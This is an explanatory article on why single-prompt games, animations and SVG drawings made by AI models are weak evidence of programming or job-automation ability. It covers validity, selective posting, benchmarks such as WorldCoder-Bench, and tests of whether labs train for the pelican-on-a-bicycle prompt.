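# Why 3D games and demos made by AI models can mislead about coding and automation ability

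## What a generated demo is taken to show

When a company releases a new AI model, people soon ask it to build something they can look at, such as a ball bouncing inside a spinning shape, a copy of Minecraft, or a racing game that runs in a web browser. They post videos of the results and compare them with other models' work. A demo task is a task that someone chooses because anyone can see and share the result at once. Model developers use demo tasks too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that an early tester had several Claude models build a game from a single prompt, and that the new model scored highest because of its graphics and polish.

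The games are working programs, and by late 2026 some of them are good. People also treat them as evidence of how well a model can program and how much of a software developer's job it could take over. A game can't provide enough evidence for those conclusions, even if they are true.

### How a prompt becomes a game

A large language model is a program that takes input text, called a prompt, and computes a likely continuation one token at a time. Tokens are numbers that stand for words or parts of words, and companies charge by the token. A model by itself only produces text and cannot open a file or run a program.

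Those abilities come from a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, files and instructions. *How coding agents work*, by the independent developer Simon Willison, explains that the harness gives the model a list of tools, such as one that runs a command in a terminal, in text that the user does not see. When the model's output contains a call to a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends the whole record back to the model, which retains nothing between requests. Software that repeats this cycle is an agent. Willison's *What is agentic engineering?* gives the definition that agents "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A coding agent writes code, runs it and revises it.

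Most game demos use Three.js, a JavaScript library for 3D graphics in the browser. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, has a prompt on its site for a complete sandbox game inspired by Minecraft. The game must use Three.js or a similar library and have an endless world of blocks and touch controls for phones.

*One-shotting a Raccoon Heist game using Claude Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) is a public record of what happened after one such prompt. On August 5, 2026, Willison gave Anthropic's model a single prompt, two old images and access to an OpenAI image generator. He asked for a 3D browser game about thieving raccoons that also worked on phones, and told the agent not to ask him design questions. The agent wrote a start page, copied Three.js into the project, wrote a script that ordered surface images from the generator, and built a basic version of the game. It then opened the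 game in an automated browser and took screenshots, which the model received as input. The raccoon was missing at phone width, and the agent fixed that. Later it added a guard dog that tracks the player by smell, and tested the dog with a script that moved the raccoon close to it.

The dog is fairly typical of what these programs contain. Its body is a stretched brown sphere, its head is a smaller sphere, and its legs are four cylinders that swing back and forth on a sine function. Kobsik (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 pushes prompt-to-game AI*, found the same method throughout a wave of demos that month. Code computes the shapes while the game runs, as well as the look of their surfaces, and one web file can hold everything. The format suits the models. ifanr's *为什么新模型发布，都要先做一个游戏？* (2026), a Chinese article on why model launches now begin with a game, points out that the public internet is full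 of browser-game libraries, tutorials and familiar types of play. The browser already handles graphics, sound and input, and a viewer needs only a link.

People call a result like the raccoon game one-shot, meaning that it came from a single prompt with no further human instructions. A one-shot result can still take a lot of computation. The agent that built the raccoon game saved seven rounds of changes before it stopped, and one Minecraft clone in Kobsik's survey used 25 million tokens. The model also didn't produce the raccoon game alone, since the harness ran the tests and another company's model generated the wall textures.

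Willison judged the game very impressive as a starting point but mediocre as a finished product. It was too easy, a player who had collected every item had nothing to do until dawn, and the raccoon's two crewmates were only decorative. Such complaints quickly become outdated. By October 28, Willison had four games he enjoyed playing, and he credited Claude Opus 5.5 in particular with better game design (Willison, 2026, *The October inflection point for vibe game development*). One of the games, a puzzle about spotting the differences between two trees, came from a single two-sentence prompt.

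### From a game to a job

When a model builds an impressive game, people infer that it is good at programming, and then that it can automate software work. These are separate inferences, and evidence for one does not support the other.

A working game is some evidence of coding skill. Even a simple shooter needs a camera that follows the mouse, a calculation of whether each shot hits, enemies that find the player, and a score and levels that use the same record of what has happened. The game can be unplayable even if each part is correct by itself. ifanr observes that a good screenshot of a web page can hide a dead button, whereas a fault in a game shows the first time the player moves or fires. Analytics India Magazine argued similarly after three coding agents each produced a nearly working copy of the shooter Counter-Strike, and called the lesson "sharper than any benchmark". A benchmark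 is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them.

A playable game shows that a model can make many parts of a program work together, but it is unclear how far this ability carries over to existing code. An agent that writes a new game starts from an empty folder and chooses a structure that suits it. Repository tasks, such as those in the benchmark SWE-bench, involve changing an existing codebase, for example to fix a reported bug or add a feature. The agent has to understand code that other people designed and make the change without breaking anything else. Some of the skill is common to both kinds of work, but how much is an empirical question that can't be answered by generating more games.

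A demo is even weaker evidence of automation ability, the ability to complete whole pieces of paid work to a standard the client would accept. A client may not know what they want until they see a wrong version of it. Axios' *The video game industry's new cheat code* (2026) described the August demos as a development that "threatens to permanently disrupt a $300 billion industry", but also listed obstacles to that outcome: most of the demos were remakes of existing games, anything original-looking could take many expensive rounds of prompting, and a major studio game can take hundreds of developers and years of work. The gap also exists outside games. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on unreliable agent testing, cites empirical work by Meimandi and colleagues, who found that evaluations of AI agents systematically fail to support the productivity claims based on them because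 of which aspects of performance they measure.

The conclusion may still be true. Anthropic's announcement of Opus 5.5 described both the one-prompt game and another tester's project, a migration of 680,000 lines of code in less than a day. The company says the migration would have taken an engineering team weeks. This is one customer's experience, as reported by the seller, but it at least involves software work. Without the game, the announcement's case for automation would be about as strong.

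### What it takes for a test to be valid

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because they also wanted to measure things that can't be observed directly. They use the term "construct validity" for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into the phenomenon of interest, a task that stands in for it, and a metric that scores performance on the task. For a game demo, the phenomenon is programming ability, the task is building a Minecraft clone, for example, and the metric is usually whether the viewer is impressed.

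Demos do well on only one of several kinds of validity, face validity, which means that a test looks right at first sight. A 3D world generated from one sentence certainly looks like programming ability. Content validity means that the tasks cover all the important parts of the phenomenon, and predictive validity means that the results forecast later performance. Two other kinds depend on comparing tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematical reasoning as an example. If several benchmarks measure it, their scores should rise and fall together across models (convergent validity), and the pattern should also separate that ability from others (discriminant validity).

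Formal benchmarks often fail these checks as well. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmark papers published between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, only about half of the papers offered any evidence of validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. But a benchmark at least has a written task and a scoring rule that critics can challenge. Kobsik noted that the August demos had no standard tasks, no rating scale and no control over the number of attempts.

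### Four ways the inference can fail

A developer may have optimised its model for the task in the demo. Suppose a company notices that reviewers always ask for a Minecraft clone, so it trains its model on several thousand good ones. The model could then produce an excellent clone without getting any better at writing payroll software.

This kind of training is called fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on chosen examples or rewards. It is a normal part of making a model. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Anthropic fine-tuned Claude Opus 4.5 to be helpful, using rewards based on human and AI feedback. Scores become misleading with task-specific optimisation, which is training or selection that raises the score on a known task more than the ability the task is meant to measure. Contamination, where a model's training data contains test tasks or their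 solutions, can cause the same distortion by accident. Popular demo prompts are exposed to contamination because people publish them with the resulting code.

The usual defence is a held-out set, meaning test tasks that the testers keep from developers so that nobody can tune a model to them. Bean and colleagues report that when researchers wrote new questions like those in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems from 2021, scores dropped significantly, probably because of contamination. They add that a test can become less useful without anyone cheating, because a field that keeps the methods that do well on one benchmark ends up with methods that suit that benchmark. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. People had the same suspicion about Willison's older test,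 a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, once it became famous.

**The task lacks features that real work has.** After a model builds a charming kart racer, a retailer might use that model to change how refunds work in a ten-year-old checkout system. Two other programs might read the same data, and one might depend on an undocumented rounding error. Building the racer didn't test whether the model could handle such dependencies. The racer had no existing users whom a change could harm, and no specification precise enough for slightly odd kart handling to count as an error.

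**The judge sees only part of the result.** A twenty-second video of a castle at sunset would not show that the gate does not open, that the game loses the player's progress when the page reloads, or that the frame rate collapses on an ordinary laptop. The raccoon game had similar faults while it was being built. On any real phone the picture came out at double size, which tests on a desktop screen did not reveal. On the victory screen, an invisible layer blocked every tap on the button for the next night. The agent found and fixed both faults, but a still image would have looked fine throughout. ifanr's argument that games are hard to fake therefore holds only for someone who plays the game, and most people who see a demo just watch it. Even a player sees the game's behaviour and not its code, so they cannot tell whether another developer could maintain the program.

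**A posted demo may be the best of many attempts.** If a model produces a good game on one attempt in ten, and a fan runs the prompt twenty times and posts the best result, the chance of at least one good game is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, assuming the attempts are independent. Viewers reasonably assume that the game they see is typical, but someone who needs a working game has only a 10% chance of getting one on the first try. Selection can also happen unintentionally, as when a hundred people each run the prompt once and only those who like their result post it.

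### Three uses of a demo

How much these failures matter depends on the use someone makes of the demo.

The most modest use of a generated demo is to show that a model can do something. One authentic case is enough, and it hardly matters how many attempts came before. If a model has produced a playable 3D game from one prompt, then models can do that. The case is authentic if no person repaired the code and the game does what the video suggests. Willison published his prompt, code and session transcript, so readers can check. Showing that a model can do a task is still a weak claim, because the model may be unlikely to succeed at it. Bean and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the highest scores came from outputs that the model rarely produced.

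To rank models, testers need to give them the same prompts, comparable tools and the same number of attempts, fix the scoring rule in advance, and run enough attempts to outweigh luck. If one model succeeds 60% of the time and another 40%, and each gets one try, the better model wins outright in 36% of contests and the worse one in 16%. In the other 48%, both succeed or both fail. Comparisons of generated games tend to be more informal. Two days after the raccoon game, Willison gave the same prompt to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and got what he called a significantly better game, with a museum to rob and crewmates to rescue. He ran each model once, in a different harness, and was the only judge. He may well have been right about the models, but the difference could also have come from the harness or from chance.

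The most demanding use of a generated game is to predict performance on other work, which is what people do when they infer job ability from a game. Even a perfectly fair ranking on games would not be enough to support that prediction. Someone would have to score many models on games and, separately, on repository tasks or paid projects, and show that the game scores predict the other scores. A plain correlation could still mislead, because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so game scores would track job performance about as well as release dates do. A more informative test is whether, among models of similar age and general strength, those that make better games also fix more bugs. The test would need repeating over time, because once developers know that buyers judge models by their games, they have a reason to improve the games alone.

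## Single-prompt demos, from bouncing balls to a Lord of the Rings scene

### The ball in the rotating hexagon

In one demo task that spread in early 2025, people asked a model for something much smaller than a game, a program that shows one or more balls bouncing inside a rotating hexagon. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a widely used community test that people often treat as a stand-in for reasoning about geometry. Anyone can judge the result in a few seconds by watching whether the balls stay inside.

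A working program needs only about a hundred lines, but several of them are easy to get wrong. The program redraws the picture about 60 times a second, and each time it has to turn the hexagon, move the balls and deal with any collisions. Suppose the hexagon has its centre at c and its corners at a distance R from the centre, and turns at ω radians per second. After t seconds, corner number k is at

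c + R (cos(ωt + kπ/3), sin(ωt + kπ/3)), with k running from 0 to 5.

Each wall is the line between two neighbouring corners. To check a ball against a wall, the program takes a corner p on that wall and an arrow n, of length 1, that points from the wall straight into the hexagon. If the ball's centre is at x, its distance from the wall is

d = (x − p) · n

where the dot product picks out the part of x − p that lies along n. The ball touches the wall when d is smaller than the ball's radius, and a negative d means that the centre has already gone through. Some programs ignore the sign and check only whether the ball is near the line. They can miss a fast ball altogether. At 1,800 pixels per second a ball moves 30 pixels between frames, so a ball with a radius of 10 can be just inside the wall in one frame and well outside it in the next.

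Then the ball has to bounce. If the wall stood still, the program could simply reverse the part of the ball's velocity v that points into the wall, which gives v − 2(v · n)n. But the wall is moving, and a ball bounces relative to the wall it hits. The point of contact has its own velocity u, at right angles to the line from the centre and equal in size to ω times the distance from the centre. The correct new velocity is

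v − (1 + e)((v − u) · n)n

where e is the bounciness, from 0 for a ball that doesn't rebound at all to 1 for one that loses no energy. The program should apply this only while the ball and the wall are approaching each other. Otherwise a ball that still overlaps the wall in the next frame gets turned back into it, and it sticks there and jitters.

A program that uses the stationary formula can miscalculate a bounce off a moving wall. If a perfectly bouncy ball hits a wall head-on at 3 metres per second while the wall moves towards it at 1 metre per second, the ball should leave at 5 metres per second, but the stationary formula gives 3. If the ball is at rest, the formula gives a new speed of zero, so the wall passes over the ball and leaves it outside unless other code pushes it back. The two formulas agree at the middle of each side, where a rotating wall moves only along its own length,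 and differ most near the corners, so someone who watches a short clip may see only plausible bounces.

### Small changes to the request

People who post results from "the hexagon test" may have used different prompts. Artificial Analysis' *Balls bouncing inside a spinning hexagon* specifies a JavaScript animation with ten balls and doesn't mention gravity or friction. Another version from 2025 requires both, along with realistic bounces off the rotating walls. Without gravity or friction, the balls keep moving in straight lines and don't settle on a wall, so a program with the resting-ball error might pass the first version and fail the second.

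The same request can also produce different results. In *Sonnet 3.7 + think could write me a rotating box /w ball*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user complained that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written a working ball in a rotating square on the first day, but the ball escaped in a later version. The user wondered whether the cause was "temperature", the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. This is one anecdote, but ordinary randomness would be enough to explain it.

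Sun and colleagues measured the effect of replacing the visual judgement with a numerical one. Each prompt gives the starting positions, velocities and container shape, and the program has to report where an object is at a given moment. They compared the answer with the result from Box2D, a physics engine. The problems came in six families, including rotating containers, gravity and multiple objects, and five levels of difficulty. Each combination had 50 test problems, with four runs of each.

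GPT-5 did best of the four models in a September 2025 comparison. With multiple objects, it solved about 80% of problems at the lowest level but only about 10% two levels up. With multiple containers, it solved only about 30% even at the lowest level. The other three models mostly stayed below 30–40% on the easier levels and close to zero on the hardest. These models are now old, and requiring an exact position is a far stricter test than requiring a convincing animation, since a small error at one bounce grows with each later one. Still, GPT-5's score fell from 80% to 10% within what most viewers would call the same task.

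The same researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on 6,000 of the easiest problems, rewarding it only when its program passed every test. After 300 training steps, it solved 70–85% of new problems at the lowest level, including the multiple-container problems that GPT-5 had usually failed. It also solved 60–70% of problems that combined two features it had practised separately, such as a moving container and gravity. But it rarely succeeded at the hard level, and it solved almost none of the problems where the starting conditions produce a perfectly repeating path. A little training can therefore put a small model ahead of a much larger one on a popular demo task, but the gains shrink as problems become less like the ones it practised.

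### A scene from one paragraph of Tolkien

By August 2026 people were asking for much more. On August 1, Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had joined Anthropic in May, posted a test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. He gave the model the opening paragraph of *The Lord of the Rings* and asked it to render the story in Three.js. Benzinga (2026) quotes him as saying the field was "starting to leave the territory" of tests such as drawing a pelican on a bicycle.

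According to The Decoder's *Unicorn, pelican, Middle-earth*, the model worked for about two hours with a budget of one million tokens, roughly $10, and wrote 5,500 lines of code. It placed and animated the objects without help, and the sound came from the audio company ElevenLabs. Karpathy put the source code online, so others can replay and change the scene.

He called the result rough but fun. The errors arose because the model could not watch the scene as video, so it checked its work with screenshots, which show where things are but give poor evidence of how they move. Every screenshot could look right even if a cart slid along without its wheels turning or a character passed through a fence between captures.

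The Decoder reports that Karpathy regards the exercise as more of a vibe check (an informal judgement from overall impression) than a hard benchmark. That seems right, because there is no correct rendering of a paragraph to compare the scene with, and no rule for choosing between a prettier village and better animation. Only one run was published, and the person judging it works for the company that made the model. Researchers have drawn stronger conclusions from less evidence. In 2023, Microsoft cited a unicorn that GPT-4 had drawn in code as evidence of spatial reasoning.

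Karpathy was more interested in the price. He argued that nobody would build a world like this by hand, but that a model makes it nearly free, and that games could one day generate such worlds on demand with the player as a character. One rough scene for $10 is reasonable evidence for that idea, because it matters more for such games that the worlds are cheap than that they are correct.

### Games at model launches

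Karpathy's scene appeared among dozens of games that people made with Opus 5 that week. Kobsik describes a snowboarding demo, a submarine game with generated music, and a shooter by Matt Shumer called Claude-of-Duty, which uses no outside images or 3D models. The shooter was a much larger job than the Tolkien scene. According to ifanr, it has about 55,000 lines of code, and Opus 5 directed several agents to write it.

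In the strongest comparison in Kobsik's survey, a user set a year-old picture of a car, made by Claude Opus 4, beside a new one by Opus 5 of a car on a dirt road. The older model had produced flat blocks of colour, while the newer one added mud tracks, vegetation and layered lighting. The prompts may not have been identical, but luck in a single run is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Comparisons between models of the same age are less clear. The testing group atomic.chat gave four models the same three physics scenes, including a tornado and a wrecking ball, and found that only Opus 5 handled all three convincingly, but it judged only a handful of outputs, and did so by eye.

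Games are now a normal part of a model launch. ifanr reports that OpenAI used game development to present GPT-6 Astra's computer skills, with a playable history of London made by a developer. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, users had it and Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models build shooters, farming games, racing games and mazes, and compared the results, time and price. OpenAI also keeps a gallery of games and 3D worlds for developers, including a toy-car time trial and a coffee-delivery game on a tiny planet. The maker of a space exploration game in the gallery describes a process that began with concept art, so the games in such a gallery may not all have come from a single prompt.

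Artificial Analysis hosts pages called MicroEvals, including the hexagon page. Each shows several models' outputs for one prompt side by side. This is an improvement on separate posts because the models receive the same request, but visitors still compare the results by eye.

*Vibecode Benchmarks*, by the developer Senko Rašić, is more systematic. It collects one-shot versions of the same four games: a strategy game, Minesweeper, a Minecraft-like block world and a flight simulator. Visitors can play each version and read its source code. Rašić's notes also show how quickly costs change. On July 25, 2026, Opus 5 built the three larger games for a total of $64 in three hours. On September 22, Opus 5.5 built them for $39 in about two hours and twenty minutes. Minesweeper seems to have become too easy to be of much interest by then, since only two small models have attempted it in 2026.

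But even in this collection, "one-shot" covers different procedures. Some models ran as agents in their makers' own harnesses, and one wrote its game in a web page without an agent. Rašić notes that he reported one bug in a game by Claude Sonnet 5, which was then fixed, and that he repaired syntax errors by hand in a Minesweeper by Gemma 4, a small Google model. Most people who post a video don't disclose such help. A single prompt can also start several agents. Willison (2026) points out in *Moonlight & Mayhem (Raccoon Heist by Codex + GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra)* that the mode of GPT-5.6 Sol that made the second raccoon game relies heavily on sub-agents, additional agents that work on parts of the job.

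### What a player finds out

Games are still a reasonable test, because playing one quickly exposes parts that don't work together. ifanr gives examples from shooters. If the camera turns but the character's direction doesn't, the player slides sideways. If a bullet reaches an enemy without triggering a collision, the gun lights up but does no damage.

Games also rely less on ready-made parts than websites do. Existing libraries supply most of a polished personal web page, and the internet has many examples of nearly the same page. A game's rules have to work together in combinations that the programmer may never have tried, such as when a player picks up ammunition while reloading just as a level ends. Some of the resulting bugs appear only after the main loop has run hundreds of times. The model also has to predict what a person will find enjoyable or annoying, which ordinary coding exercises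 rarely require.

Kobsik grants that such prompts work as a rough first gauge because anyone, programmer or not, can run them and look at the result.

### How much the word "Minecraft" supplies

A prompt can be short because a familiar name stands for a long description. Scott Hanselman, a developer and speaker who works at Microsoft, makes this objection to the Minecraft clones in *The danger of glamourizing one shots* (2026). He asks readers to consider the "semantic heavy lifting" that the word "Minecraft" does in the prompt.

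The word "Minecraft" in a prompt specifies a world made of cubes, a first-person view, an inventory for the blocks the player digs up, and nights that bring monsters. It also points to years of tutorials and open-source copies that explain how to generate hills from random noise and how to avoid drawing hidden block faces. A person who hired a programmer to build a new game would have to settle all of this first, which is a large part of the job. Hanselman describes programming as making something ambiguous extremely specific and keeping the system stable while it changes. He expects a model that works from a famous name to return the most average version of the game.

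The same reasoning applies to Karpathy's scene. One paragraph of prose doesn't specify the shape of the hills or the colour of the doors, but artists and film-makers have been depicting Tolkien's world for decades, and a model trained on the internet has many of those depictions to draw on.

Hanselman proposes a good test, asking for Minecraft without using the word, but leaving out the name may not be enough. A request for "an endless world of blocks that the player can dig up and stack" describes Minecraft so plainly that a model would probably produce the usual clone anyway. A harder test would change a rule that the usual solution depends on, for example by making blocks fall when nothing supports them. The program would then have to work out which blocks are still supported each time the player digs, and much of the familiar code would no longer fit. If the model can build the ordinary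 clone but not this version, its success with the clone depended on recognizing Minecraft.

The objection has limits. A model that assembles fifteen types of landscape, a survival mode and a working inventory into a program that runs has done some programming, however much it remembered. Requests for ordinary software also rely on shorthand, and a client who asks for a shopping cart expects the usual kind without explaining what that is. Some one-shot games have no famous original to copy. The premise of Willison's raccoon game came from text that GPT-3, a much earlier model, had generated for him in 2022. But it is still a heist game, with guards, loot and an escape, and those conventions are well known. The clones don't test the part of a job where the client wants something that differs from the convention in a way that matters.

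### WorldCoder-Bench

*WorldCoder-Bench* (2026), from a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei, uses the same format as these demos but tries to measure the results rather than rely on impressions. Each of its 2,026 tasks asks for an interactive 3D world in a single web page built with Three.js. The tasks cover physical simulations, visual effects such as materials and lighting, and applications or games with a goal.

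A browser draws a 3D world as a grid of pixels, so a program that inspects the page can detect the buttons around the picture but nothing inside it. The benchmark therefore requires every generated world to report its internal variables, such as positions, speeds and counters, under names that the prompt specifies. The testing software opens the page in an automated browser, records these variables, performs a scripted action such as a click or a key press, and records them again. It compares the change with a hidden list of requirements that experts wrote for the task. The models receive the variable names but not the list, the scripted actions or the pass marks.

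To test their checks, the researchers also deliberately broke working versions of the worlds, for instance by deleting an update to a variable or connecting a button to the wrong thing. If the checks didn't detect the damage, the team revised the checks or dropped the task.

The main result is a functional score, the weighted share of specified behaviours that a program passes when tested. The core set has 205 tasks selected for their difficulty, and an extended set has 1,621 others. A third set has three altered versions of each core task, with changes to details such as the wording, gravity, number of objects or starting positions. The table gives the scores of the five models tested on all three sets, all released in early 2026.

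| Model | Core | Extended | Altered core tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 27.8% | 42.1% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 26.5% | 40.6% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 25.3% | 37.8% | 13.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 18.2% | 29.6% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.5% | 33.8% | 13.9% |

Qwen3.6-Plus lost almost half of its score on the altered tasks. *WorldCoder-Bench* does not conclude that the model had memorised standard solutions, because the alterations differ from task to task and may simply be harder. GPT-5.4, which had the highest core score of the nine models in the full comparison, provided about 66% of the required controls and similar features that a viewer would notice in both the original and altered tasks, but the share of actions that had the correct effect fell from 26% to 18%.

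That gap between a control and its effect is the benchmark's most useful finding. The team examined 596 attempts in which no action had the correct effect. In 42.8% of them, the main problem was that the program reported its state under the wrong names or in the wrong form. In another 40.8%, the main problem was that the user's actions weren't properly connected to the state. For example, a button might respond to the wrong event, or a reset might restore one variable but not another. Other problems, including missing controls, accounted for about 16%.

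A world can fail in the first of those categories because it reports "pos" where the prompt asked for "position", which a player would never notice, so some low-scoring worlds may still be pleasant to use. When the researchers added the reporting code where a model had left it out entirely, scores rose by less than two points, from 18.2% to 20.1% for Kimi-K2.5 and from 17.5% to 18.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. They did not correct misnamed variables, which are a different fault. Still, using the names that someone else has specified is a basic requirement of work on shared code, and a demo never tests it.

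The scores also don't apply to the games of August 2026, because the models in this test were older and wrote each file in one go. The agents that made those games ran their code, looked at the result and fixed it, sometimes for hours. A current agent would very likely score higher, but a video of a kart race can't show how much higher.

The researchers compared their functional scores for 1,434 outputs with three other ways of judging the same worlds, using a measure of agreement that is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. Inspecting the page's visible elements scored −0.02. Showing screenshots to GPT-5.4 scored −0.07, so looking at a screenshot gave practically no information about whether the world met its requirements. An agent that could explore the world and read its source code did a little better, at 0.11, but it passed 45.6% of the worlds whose functional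 score was below 30%.

*WorldCoder-Bench* also estimates what the worlds are worth, but this estimate is less convincing. It multiplies the functional score by the hours a human developer would need and by a wage of $60 an hour, then divides by the cost of running the model. If a task would take a person five hours, a world that scores 20% is valued at $60, and if the model cost five cents to run, the return is 1,200 to 1. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked first by this measure, at about $19,000 of work per dollar, although it had the lowest functional score of the nine models and its programs crashed on 42.4% of the core tasks. The researchers state that the figure doesn't measure actual savings. A client would not normally pay a fifth of the price for a program that does a fifth of what it should, and someone would still have to find out which parts work.

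### Choosing which attempt to show

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in late 2025, it published a gallery of programs with the short prompts used to make them. One was a 2D space game with polished graphics and tolerable sound. Its prompt asked for a ship to fly, asteroids to blow up and computer-controlled opponents. A user who gives almost the same prompt to every new model tried to reproduce the game. He or she ran OpenAI's own wording several dozen times, on several models and settings, and got nothing comparable. GPT-5.1 reliably produced a clone of the arcade game *Asteroids*, often with one or two obvious faults and enemy ships that barely worked. In December, after releasing GPT-5.2, OpenAI replaced the examples with new outputs for the same prompts. The new space game was simpler and much closer to what the user had been getting.

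The user guessed that it would take thousands of attempts to match the original, but the evidence is too weak to show that. If there were 36 attempts, all with the same chance of success, a success rate of 8% would produce 36 failures in a row only about 5% of the time, so the true rate was probably lower than 8%. It could still have been 5%, and at that rate a company that ran the prompt 50 times would have a 92% chance of getting at least one game as good as the gallery's. Choosing the best result could therefore explain the difference, as could a different version of the model, different settings or some editing by hand. The real reason is unknown.

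Selection can also hide the difference between two models. If a model makes a good game in one attempt out of five, its chance of making at least one in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. For a much better model that succeeds three times in five, the chance is 1 − 0.4¹⁰, or 99.99%. After ten private attempts with each, both models will very likely have made a good game, and a viewer who sees one from each learns almost nothing about which model is better. The viewer would learn more from a single attempt by each model, posted whatever the outcome, because the better model is three times as likely to succeed. Seeing all ten attempts would be better still, because on average one model would make two good games and the other six.

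## A pelican on a bicycle: testing whether developers trained for one prompt

If a company posts the best of fifty attempts, anyone who runs the same prompt will soon see that the model's usual results are worse. Training the model for that prompt would mislead people more effectively, because every user would then get a good result. People have most often suspected developers of doing this for a drawing prompt, "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle".

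### How a joke became a benchmark

An SVG is a picture stored as text. The file lists shapes with their positions, sizes and colours, and a browser draws them. A language model can write such a file like any other code, but it has to get the geometry right without seeing the picture. The wheels should match, the frame should reach both axles, and the bird's feet should reach the pedals.

Simon Willison first ran the prompt in October 2024, on 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In *Pelicans on a bicycle* (Willison, 2024), he explains that he likes pelicans and was fairly sure there were no SVG files of pelicans on bicycles for a model to learn from. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet drew two circles joined by a triangle, with a grey oval for the bird's body and two legs dangling from it.

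Willison meant the test as a joke about how hard it is to compare models, but for about a year the better models did draw better pelicans. The prompt became famous. In May 2025, Willison spotted a pelican on a bicycle, animated by Alexander Chen with help from Gemini, in Google's I/O keynote. In September 2026 he found another in an OpenAI video, which he linked to in *Introducing GPT-6 Astra for developers* (Willison, 2026). People who abuse free trials to resell AI access apparently use the prompt too. *163 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”*, Willison's collected posts on the test, suggests that they use it to identify the model a service runs on, since each family of models has a recognisable drawing style.

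By July 2026, the drawings were no longer much of a guide to a model's quality. Willison wrote in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (2026) that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, drew better pelicans than GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, although he did not think it was comparable to Fable overall. Training for the prompt could produce that pattern, but so could an ordinary improvement in drawing that didn't extend to other skills.

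### Would anyone notice?

Willison's main reply to the suspicion is that a lab that cheated would get caught. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (Willison, 2025), he promised that if a model ever drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would test it on all kinds of creatures and vehicles. If those drawings were much worse, it would be obvious that the lab had trained for the pelican. He also pointed out that the best pelicans still looked awful, so any training for them was going badly. This second argument was reasonable in November 2025 but is weaker now, because by October 2026 Willison was calling the pelicans from Gemini 4 Argon excellent.

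The first argument depends on someone making the comparison properly, which is harder than it sounds. In April 2026 a Qwen model small enough to run on Willison's laptop drew a better pelican than Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.7, which got the bicycle frame wrong twice. The result made Willison (2026) slightly suspicious, so he tried a flamingo on a unicycle, one of the backup prompts he had kept secret. He preferred Qwen's flamingo as well, and concluded that Qwen wasn't cheating. His secret prompts work like the private task sets of some coding benchmarks, except that each one stops being secret once he writes about it.

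Topfi, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, then asked the same Qwen model to draw a sloth on a skateboard, an example Willison had suggested, and the result was barely recognisable. Opus 4.7 drew a much better sloth. Topfi had seen a similar drop in quality with Grok 4 Fast, which drew fairly consistent pelicans but failed to draw a mushroom in a rowboat.

The two checks on the same pair of models gave opposite results. Neither is strong evidence alone, because each rests on very few drawings and on one person's choice of the alternative prompt. A flamingo has a beak, wings and long thin legs, so training on pelicans might well improve flamingos too. A sloth on a skateboard may simply be harder for a small model. To tell these explanations apart, a tester needs to know how difficult each combination is for models in general and have each model draw it several times.

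### What OpenAI and Google have said

Willison's November 2025 post quotes a denial by Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI: "we do not hill climb on svg art". Hill climbing on a task means repeatedly adjusting a model to raise its score. The denial applies to all SVG pictures, including the pelican, but it is one employee's short statement and does not cover models that OpenAI built later.

Google has taken almost the opposite position in public. Its February 2026 announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, advertises animated SVGs made directly from a text prompt. Jeff Dean, a leader of the Gemini project, posted a video of a pelican on a bicycle, a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe in a tiny car, an ostrich on roller skates, a turtle on a skateboard and a dachshund driving a stretch limousine. Willison, who had promised to run this kind of check, gave the team "top marks" in his own *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (Willison,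 2026). The six good drawings are evidence against training on the pelican alone, though Google chose which six to show.

Neither the announcement nor the video explains how Google trained the model. In October 2026, however, Willison wrote that Google was the only developer he knew of whose staff had invested in SVG specifically. He had suggested in July that Gemini might be optimised to draw any animal on any vehicle.

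### Castillo's 1,008 drawings

Dylan Castillo published the first careful test, *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, in July 2026. He combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat) to make 48 prompts with nearly identical wording, including the famous pelican on a bicycle.

Seven models drew each combination three times, for a total of 1,008 drawings. The models were Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.7-Max, all with the same randomness setting and the same requested amount of reasoning. Castillo asked for another file when one didn't display, which happened only 11 times.

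A model judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated each picture from 1 to 5 on the animal, on the vehicle and on whether the action made sense. The picture's score is the average of the three ratings. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, recorded which way the animal faced and what else was in the scene.

Castillo first looked through the pictures himself and found no model whose pelicans on bicycles stood out from its other drawings. One GLM-5.2 pelican seemed slightly better than the rest of its grid, but GLM-5.2 had also drawn a good heron on a skateboard.

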